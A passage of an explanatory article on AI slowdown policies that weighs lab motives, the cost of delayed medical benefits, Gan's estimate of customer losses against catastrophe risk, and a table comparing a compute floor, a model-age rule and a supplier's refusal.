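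Looking at which rules a lab supports is more useful than guessing at its motives. Self-protection is a poor explanation for the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier lab, including Anthropic, but a much better one for terms that stop customers from building competing models while Anthropic keeps building its own. Amodei has also called for strict limits on chip exports to countries and companies that won't put safety first. Those limits would benefit Anthropic whether or not he has its profits in mind.

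### The cost of delayed benefits

Slower AI progress could also delay things people badly want. Some opponents think supporters of a pause should have to prove that its benefits clearly outweigh its harms, because governments let most new technologies develop without one. Fist and Khan, who favour preparing for a slowdown, agree that it would be a drastic step, since advances in AI could bring new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. If a treatment depends on a model that arrives five years late, people it might have saved will die in the meantime.

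AI can become more useful in medicine without becoming more capable. Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because labs could move staff and chips to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A compute floor would also leave more compute for users, including biologists and doctors, who would get more help from current models but wait longer for better ones. A ban on new data centres would delay better models without giving users more compute, because it would keep new chips from everyone else as well as from the labs.

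Gan estimates what customers would lose under one policy. In the least costly version, a lab spends 7.5 months using all its compute for safety research, then follows its development plan at the original pace. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, but only 4.1% over five years, because the services become much more valuable later. In the same scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

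The calculation assumes that no catastrophe would interrupt services if AI progress continued at full speed, so it exaggerates the losses from a slowdown. But it understates the loss to people who are seriously ill now, because it assumes that a delayed service is nearly as good as a prompt one. The acceptable delay depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the probability at 1% instead of 75% could reasonably reject the same policy.

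The side effects also depend on the kind of restriction:

| Side effect | Compute floor | Model-age rule | Supplier's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals catching up | Foreign labs gain on US labs throughout | Foreign labs gain most when AI is improving fastest | Rivals fall slightly further behind the supplier |
| Stored-up progress | Chips can return to research when the rule ends | Newer models are ready for research when the rule ends | Very little |
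| Safety research | Gains compute if the rule reserves a share for it | Loses the newest tools unless exempt | Outside researchers may lose help |
| Power | Favours labs with many chips and customers | Narrows the gap between labs and the public | Favours the supplier |
| Delayed benefits | Better models come later, but customers get more compute now | Better models come later, but the public may get each one sooner | Mostly limited to the users it blocks |
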